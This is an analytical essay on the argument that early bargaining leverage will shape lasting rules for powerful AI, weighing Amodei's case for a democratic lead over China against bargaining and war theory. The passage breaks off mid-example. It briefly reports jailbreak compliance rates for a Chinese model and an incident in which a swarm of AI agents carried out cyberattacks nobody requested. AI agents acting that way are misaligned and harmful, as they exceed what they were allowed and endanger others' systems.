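# Initial conditions in AI governance: early rules, bargaining leverage and who sets the terms

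## What is the argument about initial conditions?

The argument about initial conditions in AI governance is that the balance of power when states first set rules for very powerful AI will shape those rules, which will then be hard to change. A prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. From this argument, he concludes that the United States and other democracies should now get well ahead of China in AI and stay there. Critics have disputed several steps in the argument, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, has a financial interest in whether it is accepted.

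Amodei put the argument most plainly in early 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* why the United States and China should not both have a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei uses the phrase to mean millions of copies of an AI system that outperforms the best human experts. He worried that two rivals with such systems might each think they had a 90% chance of winning a war, which would make war likely. He also worried that an authoritarian government with powerful AI could become very difficult to displace. He granted that governments everywhere will get the technology eventually, but said "the initial conditions matter" because at some point countries will have to set up "the rules of the road".

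He did not want anyone to dictate those rules. He preferred a coalition of democracies to the United States alone, though he thought a coalition needs more international cooperation than states now seem willing to give. He thought even the coalition should not simply announce terms. There would be "some negotiation", and he wanted democracies to be "holding the stronger hand" when it happened.

Patel doubted that countries would ever sit down and compare their bargaining positions. Three years earlier, he had based his questions on a decisive moment two or three years away, but no such moment came, and AI just got better and spread. Amodei answered that capability can grow smoothly and still pass points that matter a great deal. At one point, a country might be able to see into every computer system that lacks an equivalent defence. At another, nuclear deterrence might stop being reliable.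 He said there could be a single critical moment, a few of them, or a window, and that the negotiation could be "implicit or explicit".

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI able to change economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" and defines it more strictly, as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

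The rules of the road are the shared limits and procedures, written or tacit, under which states build and use such AI. On actual roads, for example, a statute sets which side to drive on, while custom alone may decide who backs up on a narrow lane.

Initial conditions are the distribution of capabilities, resources and alliances when states first settle the rules for governing AI. Similarly, when three friends rent a flat together, the one who already has the key and has moved a bed in starts in a different position from the other two, whatever they later agree about the rooms.

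Leverage is the ability to get better terms because failing to agree would hurt the other side more. A home seller who can wait until spring will get a good price from a buyer who has to move by Friday, even if the seller is poorer.

Path dependence is the tendency of early events to make later outcomes more or less likely, even after the causes of those events are gone. For example, when a town lays out its streets around a mill and the mill later closes, the streets stay where they are because houses now line them.

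### Six premises

Amodei does not set the argument out in steps, but the interview and the essays around it yield six.

1. At some point AI will give its holder a large security advantage.
2. That advantage will prompt a negotiation over rules, explicit or tacit.
3. The terms will reflect leverage at the time.
4. The terms will last.
5. The terms will be better if democracies hold the leverage.
6. So democracies should build a lead now, and keep it.

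The conclusion depends on three conditions beyond the five lines above it. A lead must be achievable, the better terms it secures must outweigh its downsides, and the effort to build it must not ruin the negotiation it is meant to help. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, emphasizes the last condition. He cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to human-level general AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

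Each premise also needs its own kind of evidence. Model rankings are poor evidence for the security advantage in premise 1. Bauschard asks "Lead in what?", and wants to know whether a capability works reliably outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will disappear with the next model release. The strongest evidence so far is in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. It describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and chain together software vulnerabilities on its own, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. The capability looks real, but the Firefox figures are about defence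 and don't show how long an opponent without the model would stay exposed.

Premise 2, that a negotiation will follow, is vague. Historians can check whether states that faced a sudden shift in military technology then bargained over it, but an "implicit" negotiation could cover almost any mutual adjustment, including the gradual spread of AI that Patel described. The premise is meaningful only if there is an identifiable period in which states settle limits they had previously left open.

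Premises 3 and 4 are matters for bargaining theory and history. One would test whether terms reflect leverage by comparing past agreements with the strength of the parties at signing, paying most attention to cases where a weak party did well. One would test whether terms last by looking for rules that outlived the balance of power behind them, and counting those that a rising state rewrote. The two premises are in tension, because if terms follow leverage, a shift in leverage should reopen them. For the rules to last after the lead is gone, something other than leverage has to keep them in place.

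Premise 5 combines a value judgement with a prediction. The value judgement is that rules protecting individual rights are better than rules that do not. The prediction is that democratic governments with the upper hand would write such rules, and Anthropic supports it mostly by giving reasons to fear the alternative. The paper argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that AI may remove that dependence. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American reference models. Those figures describe companies, so they are weak evidence of how either government would behave in a negotiation. In June 2026 Amodei, in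 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also asked for new legal safeguards against AI-powered repression inside democracies, thereby conceding that democracies do not automatically behave well.

The recommendation in premise 6 depends on the size of the lead, the downsides of extending it and the rival's reaction. Anthropic puts American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs benefited less from following American ones.

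### How the claim developed

Amodei had proposed this strategy before the interview, in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He described an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, take a clear lead in AI, and share its benefits with countries that supported the entente, until even its worst adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain. In January 2025, after DeepSeek came close in some respects to the performance of American models at lower cost, Amodei defended export controls on chips as a way of "keeping democratic nations at the forefront".

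*The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, turned from the benefits of AI to its dangers. Kahn (2026) reviewed it the next day in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Amodei asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a country of 50 million geniuses appears somewhere in the world around 2027. One of the five dangers he lists is that a dictator or a rogue company built and controls this country and uses it to dominate everyone else.

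Patel brought up a line from the same essay saying, in effect, that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, and asked whether that meant the Chinese Communist Party had to go. Amodei replied that he had been exploring the view, not endorsing it, and that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would push those governments into destabilizing action now. His answer matters for any negotiation because a government has no reason to sign a deal that it expects to end its existence.

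By May the emphasis had moved from bargaining to building AI. Anthropic argued that the political systems in which the most advanced AI originates will shape its rules and norms. This influence can work through products, technical standards and customers, without any negotiation. Anthropic still sees a role for talks in the paper. It calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states, and expects engagement with China to go best when the American advantage is large. In its preferred scenario for 2028, though, democracies simply set the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the position in the interview that nobody should.

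In a June essay, Amodei said AI was like nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so", and called for a coalition that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and admit other countries as they met its standards. Ideally, the whole world would join. The coalition would contain regimes that stay committed to repression, and he gives them no part in drafting the standards.

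The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market listing in the same month. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's) would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and support for exports of American AI would widen its market. This commercial interest is a reason to check Anthropic's evidence carefully. It does not explain everything in the June essay, where Amodei also wants government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's.

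### Did the position on China change in September?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, which did not have to come strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access; companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

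This was a modest but real shift in Anthropic's position on talking to China. In May it had supported safety dialogue with AI experts in China. In September the talks were to be between governments and about the pace of development, and none of the three steps required a bigger lead before talks could begin.

Amodei conceded nothing on leverage. In the passage on China that Bauschard discusses at length, he argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, and that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". He also backed continued limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A few days later, Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, cited a remark to CBS News in which Amodei claimed "a hawkish position on China". Amodei (2026)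 confirmed this position in the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

The bigger change was in the purpose of the lead. Until the summer, it was mainly a source of security and bargaining power. In September, it also became a source of time for safety work. A country cannot easily use the same months for both purposes, because if it slows by the full length of its lead, it enters the negotiation with no lead unless its rival slows too.

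Two analyses suggest that pausing for safety conflicts less with keeping leverage than it seems to. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) attributes the American advantage to having about nine times China's computing power for AI, which slower research would not by itself give up. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese labs have less to learn from when American labs hold models back. If these analyses are right, Amodei can have most of his pause for safety and keep most of his leverage.

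Beijing may not agree to anything on that basis. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. The policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, objects to the rhetoric because he considers it unrealistic to call a country a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. He would start from what both sides stand to lose, as in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War. The study he relies on measured public attitudes, as he admits, and political leaders may be less sensitive to labels.

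### Three claims that people run together

Some of the disagreement over these texts comes from treating three claims as one: that rules should be set early, that gaining a lead should come first, and that democracies should write the rules.

A person can argue that rules should come early and care little about who is ahead, for instance because AI that escapes human control would endanger every state alike. The claim that a lead should come before rules tends to work against early rules. The long lead that Anthropic hopes for is a goal for 2028, and if serious talks have to wait for it, the world will have no shared limits in the meantime.

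The claim that democracies should write the rules goes beyond saying that they should have more bargaining leverage. A party with more leverage still has to concede something to get others to sign. Democracies also don't strictly need a lead in AI to write the rules, because other countries may copy a set of rules simply because it is convenient.

In the interview, Amodei supports the lead, says only that the rules should come at "some point", and does not go as far as saying that democracies should write them. The May and June texts come close to saying so. The September essay still supports the lead and adds that safety limits are urgent. An objection can therefore defeat one of these claims without affecting the others. If Salib is right that Beijing will never accept permanent second place, a treaty on terms written by democracies alone is probably unachievable, but the arguments for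 early safety limits and for a lead as insurance if talks fail would still hold.

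## Why would power at the negotiating table shape the rules?

Bargaining theory supports the idea that the stronger side gets better terms, but strength here means how well a side would fare if the talks failed. A government with the best AI systems in the world could still have to accept poor terms if it needed the agreement more than its rival did.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for how two parties who can both gain from a deal will divide the gain. In his solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. Each party's gain is measured from its disagreement payoff, which is what it would have if the two failed to agree. A deal that gives one party almost no gain has a product close to zero, however well the other party does, so the parties avoid such deals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under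 Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this solution to bargaining between people and AI systems.

Suppose A and B can share a total of S, and would have dA and dB without a deal. If A takes x, then B takes S − x, and they look for the x that maximizes

(x − dA) × (S − x − dB)

The two gains always add up to the same amount, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives A the share

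x = (S + dA − dB) / 2

and B the rest. In other words, each side gets what it would have had anyway, and the two split the remainder equally. There has to be a remainder. If dA and dB together exceed S, no division can satisfy both sides.

If S = 100, and without a deal A would have 30 and B would have 10, the remainder is 60. Each side gets half of it, so the split is 60 to 40. If B finds a better fallback that raises its disagreement payoff to 30, the remainder shrinks to 40 and the split becomes 50 to 50, although A is as capable as before. In the third case, failure would be a disaster for both and leave each at −20. The remainder is then 140, each side gets 70 of it, and the split is again 50 to 50.

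The third case matters for AI because some of the dangers, such as a system that escapes human control, would hurt the leading country along with everyone else. If both sides would suffer equally, a technical lead gives no leverage over the rules against that danger. A lead helps only if it means the other side would suffer more. If failure to agree would leave A, the leader, at −20 and B at −60, A gets 70. But the leader may be more exposed, perhaps because its economy relies more heavily on AI. With A at −60 and B at −20, A gets only 30.

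These figures assume equal bargaining skill. Mohseni also uses a version that gives more weight to one party's gain, to represent advantages such as patience or the ability to commit to a position. If A can claim 60% of the remainder, it gets 64 in the shared disaster, even though both sides would suffer equally from failure. A government visibly more willing to risk catastrophe could therefore get better terms, even without better technology.

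### Capability and leverage

Capability affects the split only through the two fallbacks, dA and dB. A gains half a point in the final split for each point it adds to its own fallback or takes away from B's. Better AI helps A if it would keep A safe in a world without rules, or if it lets A threaten B. It does not help much if B would do well without the deal.

In Mohseni's model, people have leverage over AI systems if the systems depend on something people supply, or if people can impose losses on them. Whether exchange alone can leave people better off than they were before AI depends on how much the systems still need them. The systems' capability is not part of that condition, but it has an indirect effect, because a given loss matters less to a party that produces more. Mohseni writes about people and machines, but the two sources of leverage also apply to states. A country that makes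 an essential component has leverage over the countries that buy it, even if its own AI models are mediocre.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, similarly treats the more powerful state in a negotiation as the one that loses less from having no agreement. That state may not be the strongest one overall, as his account of the Kennedy Round, a set of global trade talks that ended in 1967, illustrates. The United States had the largest economy at the table, but other governments apparently believed that it needed the talks to succeed, and they waited for it to concede more. The decisive concessions came only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. The administration had not asked for an extension, so the negotiators could not carry on past the deadline. This made failure believable and strengthened the American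 bargaining position.

### Fighting over which deal to choose

States usually bargain over rules, which are harder to divide than a sum of money. In his 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states often agree they should cooperate but fight over which of several workable deals to adopt. He thought that economic theories of international institutions obscured this conflict by focusing on information and monitoring. If a new arrangement can help one state without hurting another, good design may be enough to bring it about. Once no such arrangement remains, one state can gain only at another's expense, and power affects which deal they adopt.

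Krasner compared several kinds of international communication. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), governments disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. They never agreed on common rules, and the stronger states did as they pleased. Every country needed some common plan for the radio spectrum, because stations that use the same frequency interfere with each other. Power was also more evenly spread there, and states did create rules, as they did for telecommunications.

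These rules caused little conflict while the main aim was to avoid chaos, as it was for the spectrum until the 1970s and for telecommunications until the 1980s. New technologies then changed what states wanted and how much power they had. Disputes over who got what intensified, and states with more bargaining power mostly prevailed. One such dispute concerned satellites. The economist Harvey Levin describes the complaint that allocating orbits and frequencies first come, first served imposed extra costs on developing countries, which arrived later. The alternative was a detailed plan made in advance, which opponents said would freeze the technology.

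Krasner's cases support Amodei's claim that power shapes the terms, but they also suggest that too much power can prevent rules from forming. The formula implies the same. If A would have 95 without a deal and B would have 10, no division of 100 can satisfy both. A coalition with an overwhelming lead in AI might see no reason to bind itself. Amodei wants the coalition to negotiate from a stronger position, which is possible only if its lead is large enough to improve its terms but small enough that it still wants a deal.

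### Changing what happens to those who refuse

Powerful states can also change the status quo before negotiations begin. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the world*, developed the idea of "go-it-alone power" to explain why states sometimes join institutions they would rather not have seen created. A few states set up an arrangement that suits them. This leaves outsiders worse off than before, so they ask to join.

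The formula shows how a party can sign an agreement voluntarily and still end up worse off than it was originally. Suppose B has 45 under the status quo. A then forms a club with a third country, which gives A a fallback of 50 and leaves B with 10 if it stays out. If A and B bargain over 100, A gets 70 and B gets 30. B gains 20 by joining, but it is 15 worse off than before the club existed. Mohseni makes the same point about people and AI. Bargaining guarantees a party only its fallback, which can be lower than what it had before it met the other side.

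Gruber's *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* uses the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) as a real case. The United States and Canada made a bilateral trade deal in the late 1980s, Mexico asked for a similar one, and the three-way agreement began in 1994. Gruber thinks developing countries such as Mexico joined trade agreements largely because they feared being left behind while their neighbours went ahead.

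But Mexico's government also wanted a treaty that would lock in its own market reforms. It would have asked for a deal for either reason, so we can't tell from the request which mattered more. To find out, we would need to know whether Mexico would have wanted NAFTA if the Canadian deal had never existed.

Mexico depends heavily on the American market. *Mexico could lose out as Canada risks USMCA*, a Mexico News Daily opinion piece about NAFTA's successor, says that 81% of Mexican exports go to the United States, while exports make up only 11% of American GDP. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that a collapse of the agreement would hurt Mexico much more than the United States.

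Amodei's chip-sharing coalition would use go-it-alone power, giving countries outside it a reason to accept its standards even if they disliked them. Their decision to join would not show that they were better off than they would have been without the coalition.

Gruber observes in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations* that most recent international institutions leave considerable room to change their initial terms. One of his examples is the European Monetary System, a precursor of the euro, whose rules allowed periodic adjustment. A powerful state may therefore get its way on the first version of the rules and still have to accept a procedure for revising them.

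### Why lasting rules are harder to agree

Fearon argues that states can find it harder to reach a deal when they expect to interact for a long time, because the terms matter more when they will apply for decades. He accepts that the same expectation makes a deal easier to keep, since each state can punish the other's cheating later, which is why people often assume that it helps states cooperate.

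In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. They hold out until one gives in, and each pays a cost for every year without an agreement. After that they have to keep the deal despite the temptation to cheat. If the states care a lot about the future, the better deal is worth more to them and a year's delay matters less, so both hold out for longer. In the cases where delay occurs, the average wait is

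D / (r × (1 + c1 + c2 − D))

Here D is the yearly difference in value between the two deals, c1 and c2 are the amounts each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's example, D is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10%, so the average wait is one year. If r falls to 2% and nothing else changes, the average wait rises to five years.

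Fearon also considers the case where neither state knows how much the other would lose without an agreement. The state that would lose less holds out longer and gets its preferred deal. The standoff happens because neither knows in advance which state that will be. This suggests that secrecy about AI capabilities could prolong talks, because a government might hold out, counting on a lead that its rival does not believe it has.

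Fearon's main historical case is the arms race of the early Cold War. In a memo of June 1955, the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever. America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power that, he wrote, "should not be cheaply relinquished." Fearon concludes that Dulles and President Eisenhower considered the arms race costly but expected the Soviet Union to give in first. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting missile defences in 1972.

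The political scientist Matthew Evangelista reads the same period differently. He thinks most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could realistically get, which would mean there was no deal to hold out for. The disagreement depends on whether the officials who mattered saw the race as a burden. Evangelista accepts that Eisenhower and Dulles did, but he thinks the military chiefs did not and could block concessions. Fearon's reading is more persuasive for Dulles, whose memo is explicitly about waiting for better terms.

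Dulles's reasoning closely resembles Amodei's case for a stronger bargaining position, and it creates a problem for Amodei. If he persuades governments that the first rules for AI will last, he also gives each of them a reason to reject the first offer.

The difficulty may be smaller in practice. Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, and he concedes that theory gives no clear prediction once states can offer compromises. Having more parties can also speed up agreement, because the others may go ahead without a state that holds out. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the talks on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on Europe's internal market. Fearon's evidence on duration is also rough, because the cases he compares differ in many ways besides how long a deal would last. He points out that border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement would last, often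 produce long standoffs, while central banks agree quickly on short currency interventions.

### What limits the stronger side

Even a state with much more leverage needs the weaker one to keep the agreement, and a state with a bad deal has more reason to cheat. Fearon works out when cheating does not pay, on the assumption that both sides abandon the deal for good once either is caught. A state will keep the deal if

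r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − s)]

Here Δ is how long cheating goes undetected, a is the yearly gain from cheating while the other side complies, c is the yearly loss once both have stopped complying, and s is the state's yearly share under the deal.

Some invented numbers show how much the split matters. Let r be 10%, a be 2, c be 0.5 for each state, and the total yearly benefit be 1. An equal split survives if cheating would go unnoticed for no more than about 5 years. With a 90–10 split, the disadvantaged state will cheat if it expects to go unnoticed for more than about 2.7 years. If that state would lose 1.5 a year from a breakdown, the limit rises to about 6 years. A lopsided agreement can therefore last if the weaker side badly needs it or if violations are noticed quickly. If neither is true, the stronger side has a practical reason to offer more than its leverage requires.

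Procedure also gives weaker states some influence. Fearon notes that international institutions can specify who makes offers and in what order, which can change who gets what. Earlier bargains also create precedents that states come to regard as legitimate, and these can settle a dispute where several outcomes are possible. If the forum votes, weaker states can also gain influence by outnumbering stronger ones. Ronalds, in *Plugging-in the Third World*, describes the 1979 world radio conference as the first general one at which developing countries would hold a majority. IMD, a Swiss business school, reports that Brazil, Japan and Indonesia led a broad coalition that defeated proposals at a more recent world radio conference, amid a dispute over power limits for low-orbit satellites. Votes like these can block a change that some powerful actors want, but they are less useful for making a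 powerful state act. Krasner's broadcasting case suggests that strong states may ignore the forum if they don't need common rules.

Expertise plays a smaller role. Scientific agreement can persuade governments that they share a problem and would benefit from cooperating, and Fearon gives the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a possible example. But Krasner found that in communications, knowledge mattered less than power in deciding the outcome. Experts can make more deals possible without having much say in which one states choose.

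States can also link issues, so that a government that loses on one point gains on another. This helps a weak state if it controls something the stronger one wants, even in an unrelated area. The stronger state can also apply pressure this way, as with the trade restrictions Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten.

### Rules that need inspection

A limit on how a state trains or uses AI would probably require inspections inside its data centres, because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what the chips are computing. Short of war, inspectors cannot enter without the state's permission, so the need for its compliance limits the other side's power here more than anything else does.

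The Cold War record suggests how hard it is to get permission for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused them in the 1950s, when Dulles was confident of American superiority. Its leaders did not trust inspectors not to spy. Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that a mouse let into a room with cheese will take the cheese. Negotiators spent six years on a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow or how to conduct them. The 1963 treaty covered atmospheric tests, which each side could detect from outside. The 1972 agreements also avoided the problem, because by then each side could monitor the other by satellite. American leverage did not open Soviet sites to inspection in any of these negotiations, although the talks of the 1950s also failed because the Americans themselves preferred an arms build-up.

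A government would have similar fears about AI inspectors, who might learn how its laboratories build models while checking the laboratories' compliance. Technical expertise would then matter more than it did in Krasner's cases. Engineers who found a way to verify a limit without exposing trade secrets would do for AI what satellites did for missile treaties. Issue linkage could also help by giving the inspected state something in return, such as access to chips or markets, that it would lose if it expelled the inspectors.

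Control over the agenda would affect details such as who selects the sites to inspect and how much notice inspectors give. Legitimacy would probably matter less between two rivals, because a majority vote at a conference cannot force China or the United States to let inspectors into its data centres. It could still influence whether other countries adopt the same rules.

If both sides expect inspection to fail, Fearon's model implies that they will not bargain seriously. They may still hold talks for other reasons, as Dulles did when he used arms control proposals to win over public opinion. A larger lead in AI would not help then, because the stronger side could not enforce even favourable terms. Leverage is more useful for rules that a state can enforce from outside, such as conditions on the sale of chips, where the seller can stop deliveries.

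## Is it better to settle the rules early or late?

A state that expects to grow weaker should want lasting rules soon, while one that expects to grow stronger should want rules it can reopen. Both usually gain more from agreeing early than from waiting, but the state that grows stronger may later break the agreement. Not knowing who will win can make a fair deal easier to reach, but uncertainty about the technology makes a bad deal more likely.

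### When the rival is catching up

In the first example under the Nash formula, A had a fallback of 30 and B had a fallback of 10, so they split 100 into 60 for A and 40 for B. Suppose now that they have 100 to share in each of two periods, and that by the second period A's fallback has risen to 35 and B's to 45. A new negotiation would then give A 45 and B 55.

If the two sign a permanent deal at 60 to 40, B gets 40 in each period, or 80 in total. If they sign now and renegotiate later, B gets 40 and then 55, or 95. If they wait, each gets only its fallback in the first period, so B gets 10 and then 55, or 65.

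| Total over both periods | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deal at 60 to 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Deal now, reopened in the second period | 105 | 95 |
| No deal until the second period | 75 | 65 |

Both sides prefer either deal to waiting, which wastes 60 in the first period. They disagree about how long the terms should last. Durable terms are worth 15 more to A, and 15 less to B, than terms that B can reopen.

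A permanent deal also depends on B's promise to keep it. In the second period, the old terms give B 40, but it could get 45 by leaving. Unless leaving would hurt B in some other way, B will threaten to go, and A will do better by offering new terms than by letting B leave and getting 35. A can foresee this when it signs, so it has little reason to make concessions in return for a promise of permanence.

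Amodei hopes for the opposite case, in which the leader grows stronger. Even then, growing stronger is not always enough reason to delay. If A would win 75 in the second period, waiting would give it a total of 105 (30 and then 75), less than the 120 from a permanent deal at today's terms. Delay is better for A only if it expects to win more than 90 later, if little is at stake in the first period, or if signing would stop it from growing stronger. The last two conditions may well apply to AI. Rules for transformative AI have little to govern until it exists, and a deal that required Washington to drop its chip controls would shrink the American lead.

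### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used this problem to explain why rational governments sometimes fight, even though war destroys things they could have shared. In his model, a rising state cannot commit to not using the extra bargaining power it will soon have. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning, to avoid the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to attack.

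The two states in this model agree about who is stronger, and each understands what the other wants, so better intelligence would not solve the problem. Friendlier intentions might not solve it either, because a state with more leverage tends to use it even if its aims are modest.

Fearon's main illustration is the First World War. German leaders worried that Russia's growing military power would let it press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks the fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war. He does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

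Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before it leads to war. Suppose that war would destroy a fraction w of everything in dispute, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by g. If both states care a great deal about the future, the declining one prefers to fight now when

g × (1 − w) > w

If war would destroy 10% of what is in dispute, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough. At 20%, the increase has to exceed 25 points, and at 50%, no increase is large enough.

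That is somewhat reassuring where both sides have nuclear weapons, because w would be very high. It is less reassuring if one side expects AI to make nuclear deterrence unreliable, as Amodei fears, since the other side might then act before it loses its deterrent. A government could also sabotage a rival's data centres. This would destroy much less than a war, so a smaller expected shift might make it attractive, provided the rival did not escalate.

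Powell's result also bears on Patel's doubt that there will be a decisive moment. When states bargain over a source of power, each concession weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. States can still avoid war if each concession shifts the balance only a little, because the declining side can then concede step by step. War becomes a danger when a concession shifts the balance abruptly, and Powell finds that the shift has to be fairly large if war would be destructive.

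Selling a rival chips in small batches resembles the gradual case, while letting it finish a model that can break into every undefended computer system resembles the abrupt one. If AI spreads as smoothly as Patel described, the arguments for a single early settlement and for preventive action both become weaker.

The state that expects to fall behind, which today could be China, would have the motive to strike. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that alone built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning power that nobody else can check. No one could then hold that country to treaties it had signed earlier. Its rivals might accept its success if it could guarantee to share the benefits, but without a guarantee they have a reason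 to attack first. The estimate is a judgement for which the essay offers little evidence, but a more decisive lead would still make the leader's earlier promises less reliable.

The essay's suggested remedies include better lie detection, so that leaders could show they meant to keep a treaty, and AI systems that refuse to help their own government overpower other countries. A rival would have to verify that these systems would really refuse, which raises the same fears as other inspections of AI. More openness about capabilities might help negotiators agree on who is ahead, but it could also frighten the side that learns it is behind.

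Fearon describes an older remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of its new strength. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. The AI equivalent would be sharing chips or access to advanced models with a rival. That would reduce the motive for preventive action, but also the lead that Amodei wants to build.

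### Can a leader make its rules last?

A leader can also try to make its rules worth keeping. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2001) studied the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that wins such a war suddenly has much more power than the others. It can dominate them, abandon them, or build an order that they will accept for a long time. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

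Ikenberry calls the solution "strategic restraint". The leading state joins institutions that limit how it can use its power, and in return the weaker states agree to stay in them. For instance, a council where the weaker states can object to the leader's plans gives them some protection after they have signed. He compares the result to a constitution, under which a party can accept losing an election because it does not lose everything.

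In the two-period example, A could write a concession into the deal from the start, moving the split from 60–40 to 55–45 in the second period. B would then gain nothing by walking out, and A would get 115 in all, 10 more than if B reopened the terms and won 55. A could instead build institutions that make leaving worse for B, such as a shared market. If leaving lowered B's payoff by more than 5, B would keep to the original terms.

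Ikenberry's main case is the United States between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, the NATO alliance and the Bretton Woods institutions for money and development. He recognizes that weaker states had a reason to wait for a better deal if they expected American power to decline. In his view, the limits on American power made joining safer for them, and those limits were more believable because most of the leading members were democracies.

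The order among these countries survived the end of the Cold War and the loss of their common enemy, which Ikenberry considers strong evidence for his theory. It is weaker evidence that rules last after the state backing them loses power, because the United States was still the leader. By Ikenberry's own account, it then led its nearest rival by a wider margin than any leading state had in three centuries.

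Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubted that such institutions effectively limit a dominant state. The United States' invasion of Iraq in 2003 without UN Security Council authorization supports his doubt. In *Reflections on After victory* (2019), Ikenberry reconsidered his argument in light of developments including Iraq and the rise of China.

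Ikenberry's theory partly supports Amodei. Ikenberry thinks a leader can more easily trade restraint for lasting rules when power is very unequal, although Krasner's broadcasting cases show that a strong state may see no need for rules at all. A coalition that followed Ikenberry's advice would have to accept real limits on itself, such as inspections of its own laboratories or a procedure that let outsiders block some decisions. Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, in which democracies set the rules, would give outsiders little reassurance of that kind. The theory also works best among democracies, so it gives more reason to hope for an agreement between Washington and its allies than for one between Washington and Beijing.

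### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The two-period example assumes that both sides know B will catch up. With AI, the two sides may not know who will come out ahead, and this uncertainty can help them agree. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, makes this argument in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The paper concerns deals made before or early in an "intelligence explosion", when AI speeds up its own development and progress becomes extremely fast.

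The reasoning is the same as for insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can make a deal before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Suppose that A and B each have an even chance of ending up with 80 out of 100 or with 20. Each values a share by its square root, so that going from 20 to 30 matters more than going from 70 to 80. The gamble is then worth

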